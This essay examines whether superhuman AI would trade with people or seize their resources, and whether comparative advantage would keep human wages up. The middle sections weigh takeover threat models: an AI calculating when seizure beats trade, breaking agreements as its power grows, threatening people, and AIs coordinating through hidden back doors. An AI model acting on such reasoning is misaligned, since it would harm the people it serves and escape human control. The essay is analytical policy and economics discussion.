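Measuring people and AI on the same scale would show how far apart they are. One candidate is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, because people can try to predict the same passages.

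The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came in position i, its perplexity over N words is:

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is appealing because almost any kind of knowledge helps with prediction. Understanding a proof, for example, helps a model predict its next line.

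But an average over every word in a text can hide large differences in ability. Suppose a model reading a detective novel improves enough to name the murderer with 90% confidence instead of 10%. If the novel has 100,000 words, the improvement on that one word reduces the model's perplexity by only about 0.002%, because almost none of the other words depend on solving the mystery.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to when AI passes people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models of the time predicted text better than people. Models of that size could hardly add two short numbers, so AI was superhuman by this measure before it was much use to an employer.

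## Why do people not trade with ants, and would AI trade with people?

Two parties can strike a bargain even if one is far more capable, as long as both can make requests and keep promises. People who doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. Grace therefore thinks the usual explanation for the lack of trade is mostly wrong, namely that ants have nothing people want and that people could simply take it if they did.

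### What ants could sell

Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, look for leaks behind a wall or keep other insects off crops. People can't get much of this work by force, and destroying a colony would gain them only its dirt and a few crumbs of food.

Grace estimated what such work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raised this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people in the United States costs around $35 an hour.

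This estimate is very rough. A colony that eats 2 kilograms a day could not live on 70 grams of meat, so either far fewer than a million ants were working on the carcass or most of the colony was feeding elsewhere. Either way, ants would be cheaper than Grace assumed. But a person might sweep the floor in ten minutes for about $6, so the saving is small. Grace considers cafeteria floors among the jobs where ants have the least advantage, and expects ants to do much better on pipes and skyscrapers.

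In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Even with a shared language, ants may lack the necessary concepts, and may not have the memory or lasting identity to keep a promise made five minutes ago. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400, but only because what the ants do anyway happens to be useful.

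AI systems already talk to people, so this obstacle does not apply to them. Grace also considers the worry that a superintelligence's concepts would be too far beyond ours for any conversation, but she replies that trade needs very few shared concepts. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain, and the idea is simple. The comprehension claim could therefore be true even if the dealing claim is false.

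Grace concedes that although ants can do many things that people can't, there may eventually be nothing people can do that AI can't. She expects people to become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. But she sees no reason why people must become useless as soon as AI becomes powerful, and thinks they might have niche uses for a while.

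Communication also makes threats possible, which weakens her argument. Nobody can force an ant to clean a pipe, partly because an ant can't understand what will happen if it refuses. Slave owners forced people to work by making threats that those people could understand. An AI that could talk to people could offer them wages or threaten them.

### Animals that come close to trading

If ants lack only the communication and reliability needed for trade, animals that have some of each should come closer to trading with people. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees, open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique summon the birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg, 2016) compared this call with other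 human and animal sounds on experimental honey hunts. The call raised the chance that a bird would guide the hunters from about 33% to 66%, and the chance that they would find a nest this way from 17% to 54%.

This partnership needs little trust, because the hunters and the birds want different parts of the nest. The Yao do leave wax for the birds. According to *To Bees or Not to Bees*, a 2025 study, they believe that birds left without wax will lead them to fewer nests and may lead them to dangerous animals instead. The study found that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as a punishment. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) reports that the partnership has vanished from many parts of Africa. People who can buy sugar have less reason to follow a bird, and good signals don't keep a trade going if one side stops wanting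 what the other offers.

Adam Smith remarked that dogs never make a "fair and deliberate exchange" of bones. *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006) begins with this remark and then describes how the researchers taught capuchin monkeys to use money. Each monkey had 12 metal discs to spend, one at a time, with either of two experimenters. One sold pieces of apple, and the other sold grapes or cubes of gelatin. The researchers then doubled the amount of apple a disc would buy and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before.

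All three monkeys in this test ended up with more apple. Two went from five or six pieces per session to about 13, because they also spent more of their discs on it. The third went from six pieces to nine but kept spending half its discs on apple, so it may not have noticed the price. At least two monkeys responded to prices much as human shoppers do. But the experimenters provided most of what a market needs, since they set the prices, honoured every exchange and kept the other monkeys out.

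Chimpanzees mostly fail to trade with each other when no one enforces the exchange. Brosnan and Beran (2009), in *Trading Behavior Between Conspecifics in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes*, tested chimpanzees that had used symbols since infancy. In the last test, two of them, Sherman and Lana, each received four tokens marked with the symbols of four foods. Only two of those foods were available to each animal, so each needed two of its partner's tokens to get everything on offer. They had already passed tokens to each other accurately in sessions where an experimenter required it. Without that enforcement, they traded a little in the first session and hardly at all in the second.

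Brosnan and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees may not have trusted each other, or may have been unable to keep both animals' needs in mind. They also describe a 1978 experiment in which Sherman and another young chimpanzee used symbols to ask each other for tools. The chimpanzee who received the tool kept sharing the food he got with it, even after the experimenters stopped rewarding his partner for helping. Sherman therefore cooperated when he and his partner could make requests, and mostly stopped when they had no agreed way to make them. This fits Grace's explanation, though two experiments with so few animals can't confirm it.

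Species also differ in how willing they are to hand things over, for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. Pele, Dufour and colleagues counted 328 transfers of tokens between bonobos and 264 between orangutans, but only five between chimpanzees and four between gorillas (*Token transfers among great apes*).

Even with a human partner, chimpanzees turn down some good deals. Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzee Autarky*, gave ten of them food that they could either eat or swap. They swapped 93% of their carrot pieces for grapes but only 2% of their apple pieces, although they chose grapes over apples 79% of the time when offered both. One possible explanation is fear that the partner will keep both items. If an animal expects its partner to honour the deal with probability q, it should give up food worth v for food worth w only if:

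q × w > v

If q is 80%, the new food must be worth at least a quarter more than the old one. A grape may easily be worth that much more than a carrot, but not than a piece of apple. The experimenters never cheated, so the caution would have to come from life among other chimpanzees. Brosnan and colleagues also point out that chimpanzees respect possession but not ownership. They generally leave alone what another animal is holding, but not what it has put down. An animal in such a society can't store goods for later trade or specialise in producing more than it can carry.

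The long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali bargain much better. They steal from visitors and return the goods to temple staff in exchange for food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, found that people tried to buy back 99% of stolen phones, wallets and similar items but only 8% of empty containers. Older macaques had learned which items people valued more. When experimenters offered two objects, adults took the more valuable one in 70 of 80 trials, while juveniles took it in only 45. Adults also waited for more offers of food before giving up the more valuable items.

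Together, these cases suggest that trade needs signals, enough memory to connect a service with its payment, something that holds each side to the bargain, and something worth having.

| Parties | Signals | What holds them to the bargain | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and ants | None | Nothing | Nothing, though ants could work for sugar |
| Honey hunters and honeyguides | Calls in both directions | They want different parts of the nest | Guidance for access to wax |
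| Capuchins and experimenters | An open hand and food on display | The experimenter always pays | Discs for food |
| Two chimpanzees | Few | Nothing, without an experimenter | Very little |
| Macaques and temple staff | Offers and refusals | The macaque keeps the item until it is satisfied | Stolen goods for food |
| People and AI | Ordinary language | Unsettled | Work for pay, while people have useful skills |

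The macaques meet all four conditions, but their visitors would hardly call it trade. They profit because they take things first and bargain afterwards.

### Why trade rather than take?

Grace explains why a powerful party might want to trade, but not why it would leave the other side's property alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses the second question in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering people who expect superintelligences to ignore Earth because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky notes that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

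The stranger also couldn't count on getting the money by selling Arnault a biscuit, even if Arnault wanted one very much, because he can buy biscuits more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that comparative advantage lets both sides gain from trade, but points out that this doesn't mean people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into something worth more than $77 to a superintelligence. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay, and owners sent many of them to glue factories.

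Suppose trade with people is worth t a year to an AI, while the land and sunlight they use would be worth r a year to it. If it seizes them, it loses the trade and pays a single cost C for the conflict. Over N years, seizure pays if:

(r − t) × N > C

Comparative advantage implies that an AI's yearly gain from trading with people, t, is above zero when the two sides can trade, but not that it is above r, the yearly gain from seizing their resources. If r is 5, t is 2 and the one-time loss from war, C, is 60, seizure overtakes trade after 20 years. The losses from a short war would hardly deter an AI that expected to exist for thousands of years.

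This is a sound objection to the view that gains from trade guarantee peace. Yudkowsky accepts that it applies only to an AI that doesn't care what happens to people. He calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that wanted people to survive could easily spare that much. He also accepts that the argument assumes at least one AI would want all the sunlight it could get. He expects this because companies make more money from AI that pursues its tasks tenaciously, and will go on building it.

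Seizure is not always cheaper than trade, even for the more powerful party. In an online discussion of the ant comparison, one participant pointed out that people would gain by supplying mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed never to bite anyone. This might cost less than exterminating them, but nobody can make such an agreement with mosquitoes. Another participant objected that extermination is a one-time cost. Both points matter because, in the inequality, a high C favours trade but a large N makes C less important.

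### Can people and AI make promises that hold?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They think the law could make peace more attractive to both sides by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and whichever side attacked would lose future trade.

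For example, suppose each round of trade is worth 3 to an AI, while an attack is worth 10 in total but ends the trade. If the chance of another round is always d, continuing to trade is worth an average of:

3 / (1 − d)

This is more than 10 if d is above 70%. But if people become less useful and each round is worth only 0.3, d has to be above 97%. Future trade therefore protects people less as they become less useful, and Grace thinks they will eventually have very little to sell.

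Changes in power create another difficulty. Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model of war to AI with roughly human abilities. War wastes resources, so some division of the disputed goods is usually better for both sides than fighting. Suppose the goods are worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning them, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the AI and 30 to people, so both sides gain from any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70.

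But if the AI expects to have a 95% chance of winning next year, war will then be worth 85 to it, and it will have a reason to break the agreement. People who foresee this may prefer to fight while they are stronger. Goldstein thinks such failures of commitment are especially likely between people and AI because AI's abilities can grow suddenly. The two sides may also disagree about who would win, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret. So although AI can express a promise far better than an ant can, people may have less reason to believe an AI's promise than another person's.

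### Would property rules protect people with nothing to sell?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe even after AI stops needing their work. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the inhabitants respect their property. Hanson hopes that robots will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will protect people.

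In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why a powerful majority might leave a weak group alone. If most of society robs one group, everyone else has to wonder which group will be next. A group with many ties to the rest of society is also harder to rob, because it would hear of the plan early, and its friends and business partners would suffer too. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he therefore recommends that people and robots live among one another and share the institutions that keep the peace.

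Guive develops this argument in *The case for AI property rights* with the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Guive thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He expects AIs that own property and earn wages to reason the same way about robbing humans, even if human labour is worthless. The economic damage adds a yearly cost to the inequality for seizure. If that cost is larger than r − t, seizure never pays, however long the AI expects to exist.

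The argument depends on whether AIs would see an attack on people's property as a threat to their own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. Human history supports this. Slave-owning societies protected the property of free people for centuries while denying slaves almost any property of their own, and the owners did not conclude that their own property was at risk.

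The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks. Most workers have a personal interest in protecting pensions because they expect to grow old, but no AI expects to become human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post about the argument from law, asks whether the stability of law depends on human traits such as empathy and conformism. If it does, a society of AIs might not have that stability. People would be safer if they and AIs owned shares in the same companies, because it would be hard to cancel one group's claims without disturbing the other's.

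AIs might also need general rules less because they could trust each other in ways that exclude people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Guive replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI gets so far ahead that it doesn't need other AIs, but he puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could cause this at only 5–10%. He expects AI to join human institutions gradually because its abilities are so uneven. His examples included AI's inability to fully replace junior programmers and its difficulty booking flights, but such weaknesses are disappearing quickly.

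### The precedent of colonisation

Yudkowsky cites the European settlement of the Americas as a case where trade did not protect the weaker side. Native Americans and colonists could talk to each other and traded furs and deerskins on a large scale. But Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than their land, and the colonists took the land.

Guive doubts that seizing native land by force was in the colonists' interest. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade tribes such as the Cherokee to farm more efficiently, so that they would need less land and settlers could acquire the rest peacefully. Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other tribes and sent them to Oklahoma. Guive argues that this made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars with them. He also notes that British rulers in India did not confiscate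 all property there, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The clearest case he knows of total seizure that benefited the colonists is Tasmania, where they killed many of the inhabitants and removed the survivors. He concludes that the greatest danger comes from a separate and far more powerful society that arrives suddenly.

The fate of the Cherokee is worrying. They could negotiate, had treaties, and had changed how they farmed as Jefferson wanted, but they still lost their homes. Even Jefferson's peaceful policy aimed to leave settlers with most of the land. Guive may be right that removal was costly for the United States as a whole, but the settlers who got the land did not bear most of those costs. An AI that seized human property could similarly keep the gains while every other AI shared the loss of trust. A rule against seizing property would hold only if the other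 AIs punished the one that broke it, and the federal government failed to punish settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

Even secure property rights would protect people only in proportion to what they own. A landowner could live on rent from AI tenants without doing any work useful to an AI. Someone with only their labor to sell would need an employer who still wanted it and paid enough to live on.

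## If AI is better at everything, does comparative advantage keep people in work?

Many economists think employers could still have a reason to hire people even if AI did every job better, because of comparative advantage, an idea that David Ricardo set out in 1817. The theory explains who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay any minimum amount.

### Reports and repairs

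Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. For each repair, the AI gives up ten reports it could have written, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, even though the AI is a hundred times faster at them.

Both sides gain at any price between one and ten reports per repair. At a price of five, the person earns five reports for an hour's work instead of the one they could have written, and the AI's owner gets a repair for five reports instead of ten.

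Whether the person can live on this depends on what the AI's time is worth. If there is only one AI and customers pay $5 for each report, an hour of its time is worth $5,000. Each repair it makes instead of writing reports costs its owner $50 in lost sales, so the owner would pay a person up to $50 an hour to do repairs.

Now suppose anyone can run another such AI for $1 an hour. People would start more of them and undercut each other until $1 bought either 1,000 reports or 100 repairs. A repair would then sell for one cent, so the person, who does one repair an hour, would earn one cent an hour. Trade still benefits both sides, since the person would earn only a tenth of a cent an hour by writing reports. But a ten-hour day would pay only ten cents. At the price of sugar in Grace's estimate for feeding ants, that buys about 260 calories, roughly an eighth of what an adult needs each day.

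The AI's abilities are the same in both cases, and so is the person's comparative advantage. Only the cost of adding another AI has changed. The economist Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives a general rule for who does what. Let w be a person's hourly wage, c the price of an hour of AI time, and L and A the amounts of a task that the person and the AI can do in an hour. It is cheaper to hire the person if:

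w / L < c / A

The highest wage a person can get for a task is therefore c × L/A. In the example, L/A is 1/100 for repairs, so the highest wage is $50 an hour when AI time costs $5,000 an hour, and one cent when it costs $1. Some wage is always low enough to get a person hired. The disagreement is about c, the hourly cost of AI time. Restrepo (2025) concludes from a formal model that wages eventually converge to the cost of the computing that could reproduce a person's work.

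### Will AI always have something better to do?

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he reposted with some clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task. In his example, an hour-long appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor. But the compute the AI doctor would use could instead produce $2,000 of value by doing electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would waste $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Smith adds that customers in a society made extremely rich by AI might readily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

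Hendrickson explains how prices could keep people in work. As AI improves, employers want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are cheaper than AI for some tasks. He argues that running more AI agents doesn't avoid this, because they need compute too and bid up its price. In a richer economy, people also divide work into finer tasks and invent new products, which creates more jobs. But he concedes that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone were living at subsistence.

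When readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that its opportunity cost would still rise without limit, because more AI means a richer society with more demand for AI. That follows only if valuable new uses for AI keep appearing at least as fast as the compute to serve them. Opportunity cost depends on the most valuable use not yet served, which may be worth little even if earlier uses were worth a fortune. People would pay almost anything for their first litre of water each day, but where water is plentiful, it is cheap and they wash their cars with it. Similarly, if there were enough compute for all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, using the next unit to see patients wouldn't take any away from that engineering.

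His 2026 clarification is more cautious. He explains that he only meant well-paid jobs were possible, and that they depend on a limit on AI that does not apply to people. A shortage of compute would be such a limit, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, asked why anyone who cared only about wealth would support human workers instead of putting every spare resource into more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that companies could still build more factories, of an older type if necessary, and Smith agreed. They concluded that people would have plenty of work if either nature or the law limited the supply of AI, though Newman does not expect nature to limit it.

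A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, argues that nature will limit the supply of computing power. It says the smallest possible transistor gate is one carbon atom wide, which leaves room for only about a 140-fold improvement in density, less than the 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's level between 2022 and 2024. But the calculation considers only one dimension. If transistors could shrink 140-fold in both length and width, about 20,000 times as many would fit on a chip. More importantly, a limit on computing per chip doesn't limit how many chips people can make.

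Recent estimates suggest that AI will be scarce for a few years but probably not permanently. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using leading models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so that equals roughly 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks, compared with a world workforce of over 3 billion. At that level, AI is scarce enough for Smith's argument to hold for a while, at least for jobs that need the best models.

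But Epoch AI estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. It also found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, AI work that costs $100 an hour today would cost less than five cents an hour in three years. A shortage of the newest models doesn't protect someone whose job an older model can do. The benchmarks don't cover physical work, which may stay expensive to automate for longer because it also needs robots.

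### Is AI a worker or a product?

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, describes two well-supported expectations in economics that conflict when applied to AGI. When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a product grows, manufacturers make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls. AGI would be both labour and a manufactured product. The first expectation implies that it will stay expensive and leave well-paid work for people, while the second implies that it will become cheap and pull wages down.

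Hendrickson's claim that extra agents bid up the price of compute relies on the first expectation. Byrnes replies that supply also responds. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would cost more only until factories caught up. The price of AGI at any moment depends on whether new uses for it or new chips and robots are arriving faster. If both arrive quickly, Byrnes expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year, a rate most economists don't find credible.

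In that essay he doesn't settle which side will win the race, but he guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that the compute and electricity for a superhuman AGI would cost well under ten cents an hour at today's prices. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he blames the confusion partly on the words "labour" and "capital". These words divide things by whether they are human, and they carry assumptions that AGI would make false, such as that a machine cannot start a company or learn a new trade by itself.

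People often compare AI to a talented colleague, whose presence doesn't stop others from finding good jobs. One of Byrnes's readers replied that people might instead be like the workers who struggle to get any job today. In an economy with a hundred AIs for every person, the reader noted, unemployment would be only 1% if every AI had a job and no person did. Byrnes agreed with the reader about wages. So even if economists are right that an economy always finds uses for more workers, those workers may be AIs, and people may still be out of work.

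### When the cheaper worker is also worse

Another objection, from Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, is that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate, and few companies would let a person drive a van if AI were safer. A reader replied that people would be much cheaper than AI, because AI would be used for research worth enormous sums.

This reply works when AI time is expensive, as Smith's figures show. An AI appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient, and a human doctor's is worth $200. If AI time costs $2,000 an hour, the patient would lose $1,000 on the AI appointment and is better off hiring the human for anything under $200. But if AI time costs $5, the AI appointment leaves the patient $995 better off, while the human's would leave them only $200 better off even if it were free. Five mediocre diagnoses don't add up to one good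 one, so the human's wage for this kind of work could fall to nothing, and the doctor would have to find a job where low quality matters less.

Newman also pointed out that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and that the jobs left for people might change too quickly for them to adapt. Smith accepts the second point. He imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, then becoming too valuable in other work to keep using there. Comparative advantage might then favour human doctors, but medical schools would have declined in the meantime and there would be hardly any doctors left to hire.

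### Land, energy and the cost of living

Wages could fall a long way in dollars while people went on buying as much as before, provided that AI made prices fall just as far. In the example, an hour of repairs buys ten reports whether the wage is $50 and a report costs $5, or the wage is one cent and a report costs a tenth of a cent.

Food and housing are the likely exceptions, because they need land and energy that AI could also use. Smith worries that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. Growing crops for sale elsewhere probably made it worse, because local resources went to distant buyers who could pay more.

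Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, explains the problem with a standard equation for the output of an economy. With illustrative exponents, it is:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × T^0.1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (people and AIs together), K is capital such as factories and roads, and T is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product, which here is 0.6 × Y / L.

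If the number of AIs grows so quickly that L rises a thousandfold while everything else stays the same, the wage falls by about 94%, because too many workers share too few tools. But AIs could build more factories. If K also rises a thousandfold, the wage falls only by half, and doubling A restores it. The remaining fall comes from the shortage of land, which would hurt wages less than a shortage of factories but last longer.

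Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AIs will mean lower wages, even if capital grows as fast as the number of AIs. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

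These probabilities are mostly judgement. A limit that matters after thousands of years is little guide to the next 20, and with these exponents, modest progress is enough to make up for scarce land. On the other hand, the equation treats a person and an AI as equal workers, with better technology helping both. If technology made only the AIs more productive, people could become worse off long before progress stopped.

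A more direct reason wages could be low is that people need more energy than AI to do the same work. Suppose an AI makes 100 repairs an hour using one kilowatt, and electricity is its only running cost. A repair is then worth a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, so someone who makes ten repairs a day earns enough to buy a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. An adult's daily food contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and growing it takes much more. A change in the price of electricity would not help, because the value of a repair would change by the same proportion. To earn enough, the person's output per unit of energy would have to be closer to the AI's.

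Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a lower limit on wages. If pay fell below subsistence, workers died or had fewer children, and the shortage of labour raised wages again. Barnett points out that AI removes this limit, because AIs can keep working for wages too low to feed a person.

Maxwell Tabarrok replies in *What about the horses* that human wages have risen even though the supply of human labour has grown enormously, because technology and capital grew faster. He expects even better results from AI, since it would speed up technology and only partially substitute for people. He is right about the history, but the extra workers were people, who had to eat and took about twenty years to raise, and AI has neither constraint. The AGI in Barnett's argument is also more than a partial substitute, because it can replace people in every task, including new ones.

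The economist Daniel Susskind argues, partly from comparative advantage, that AGI would leave some work for people. But in *What will remain for people to do*, he says that no economic law guarantees enough demand for that work to give everyone a living. In his models, wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks.

Smith proposes restricting data centres so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. Limiting the number of AIs could raise wages. If the limit made AI time worth $5,000 an hour again, repairs would again pay $50, and the owners of the permitted AIs would keep most of the gains. Limiting electricity is a less dependable way to raise wages, because better chips and software get more work out of the same power every year. It would do more to keep food and heating affordable than to keep wages high.

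### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. Their numbers in the United States grew several-fold in the nineteenth century, even as railways spread, because people still needed them to carry goods to and from stations. By 1900 the country had more than 21 million horses and mules. Lorries and tractors then took over short journeys and farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Europe has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890, although the worldwide fall is only about 40%.

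Yudkowsky points out that a horse's work was not always worth its hay. Suppose lorries cut the price of a day's haulage from $3 to $1, and a horse costs $2 a day to feed and stable. Haulage may still be the horse's best job, but its owner loses $1 a day. Smith notes that feed was getting cheaper, and thinks the important costs were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. Once owners had better uses for both, comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work.

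The use of horses rose for a long time before it fell, which is a reason not to rely on past wages to predict future ones. Smith reports that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. But an observer in 1900 could have made the same kind of argument about horses and steam engines. Smith also mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages stay up while a few tasks still need people, then drop suddenly when machines can do the last of them.

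The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Horses were property, while people can own land and shares, which might become very valuable in an economy full of AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income. People can also vote to tax or limit AI. Newman replies that politics would then be what protects people, and the argument from comparative advantage would have failed.

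Some people will pay extra for a human singer or hairdresser. But Byrnes points out that people can't live by serving each other if they also buy things from AI. A singer and a hairdresser with $100 between them can pay each other indefinitely. If each also spends $5 a day on food that AI produces, and the AI's owners buy nothing from them, their money runs out in ten days. To keep going, they need another source of income, or customers who have one.

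Property and votes could thus keep people from sharing the fate of horses, but only a limit on AI, or customers who prefer people, would raise the price of their work. This argument doesn't require AI to differ from people in kind. The AI in the example writes the same reports and makes the same repairs as a person, and anyone could follow how it does them. Exact copying would make it easier to add more AIs, but wages would fall just as far if developers had to train each one separately, as long as training was cheap. Even an AI that was no faster or better than a person would hold that person's wage to ten cents an hour if anyone could hire another such AI at that rate.

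## What would people earn if computing could replace any human skill?

The price of AI time sets that ceiling on wages, but comparative advantage does not explain what the price will be. The economist Pascual Restrepo derives it in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). His model is the most exact version of the view that people and AI differ only in degree. Restrepo assumes that any human skill is equivalent to some finite amount of compute, so AI with enough compute could do whatever a person does.

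### Measuring a skill in compute

Restrepo divides the economy into types of work. The amount X of each type is what people do plus what computers do:

X = L + Q / α

L is the amount of human labour, and each person does one unit of work in a given period. Q is the compute used for the same work, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If α is 1,000, then 1,000 units of compute can replace one worker. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite.

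The model has two premises:

1. Developers create AGI, so α becomes finite for every type of work and settles at some final value.
2. The total amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

The first premise covers physical and social work too. Restrepo counts the energy that robots use as part of compute. He accepts that a therapist's human touch may be impossible to copy, but thinks enough compute could make up for its absence. His example is an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Such an AI might need far too much compute to be practical, in which case α is very high but still finite. In this model, AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but some work may not be worth automating.

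Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which is valued but not needed for growth. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed while the economy grows, its value rises without limit. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

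The word "bottleneck" can mislead. In Restrepo's model, it means work that AI is certain to take over. The economists Benzell and Fradkin report in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that people at the conference where he presented the model wanted him to change the term, because they were used to calling something a bottleneck if AI can't yet do it.

He reaches five conclusions about the long run:

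1. Computers do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.
2. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
3. Output becomes a sum of what compute and people contribute, and it grows as fast as compute does.
4. Wages settle at the value of the compute that could reproduce a person's work.
5. The labour share falls towards zero.

### Why people and AI don't divide the work between them

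Comparative advantage seems to imply that AI should do some types of work and people the rest. In his slides, Restrepo imagines AI making bread while people make wine. To see why this doesn't last, suppose that people want both, and that output is:

Y = √(bread × wine)

Suppose an economy has 100 people and a million units of compute, and each person or unit of compute can make one unit of bread or one unit of wine. Total output is √(bread × wine). If AI makes only bread and people make only wine, output is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000. Because bread is plentiful and wine is scarce, moving one unit of compute from bread to wine would add about 50 to output through the extra wine and subtract 0.005 through the lost bread. The owners of compute therefore keep moving it until the economy makes equal amounts of each, and output rises to about 500,000.

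This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. A much larger country can make both goods, and its costs then set their prices. People could still specialise in wine, but they would have to sell it at the price of AI's wine.

Once computers make both goods, someone who makes a unit of wine saves one unit of compute, which can make something else. The economy can therefore count each person as extra compute:

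Y = A × (total compute + compute-equivalent value of all workers)

A worker's compute-equivalent value is the amount of compute needed to reproduce what they do. People earn most by doing whichever work within their abilities would take the most compute to replace. A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, so the wage is:

wage = A × α

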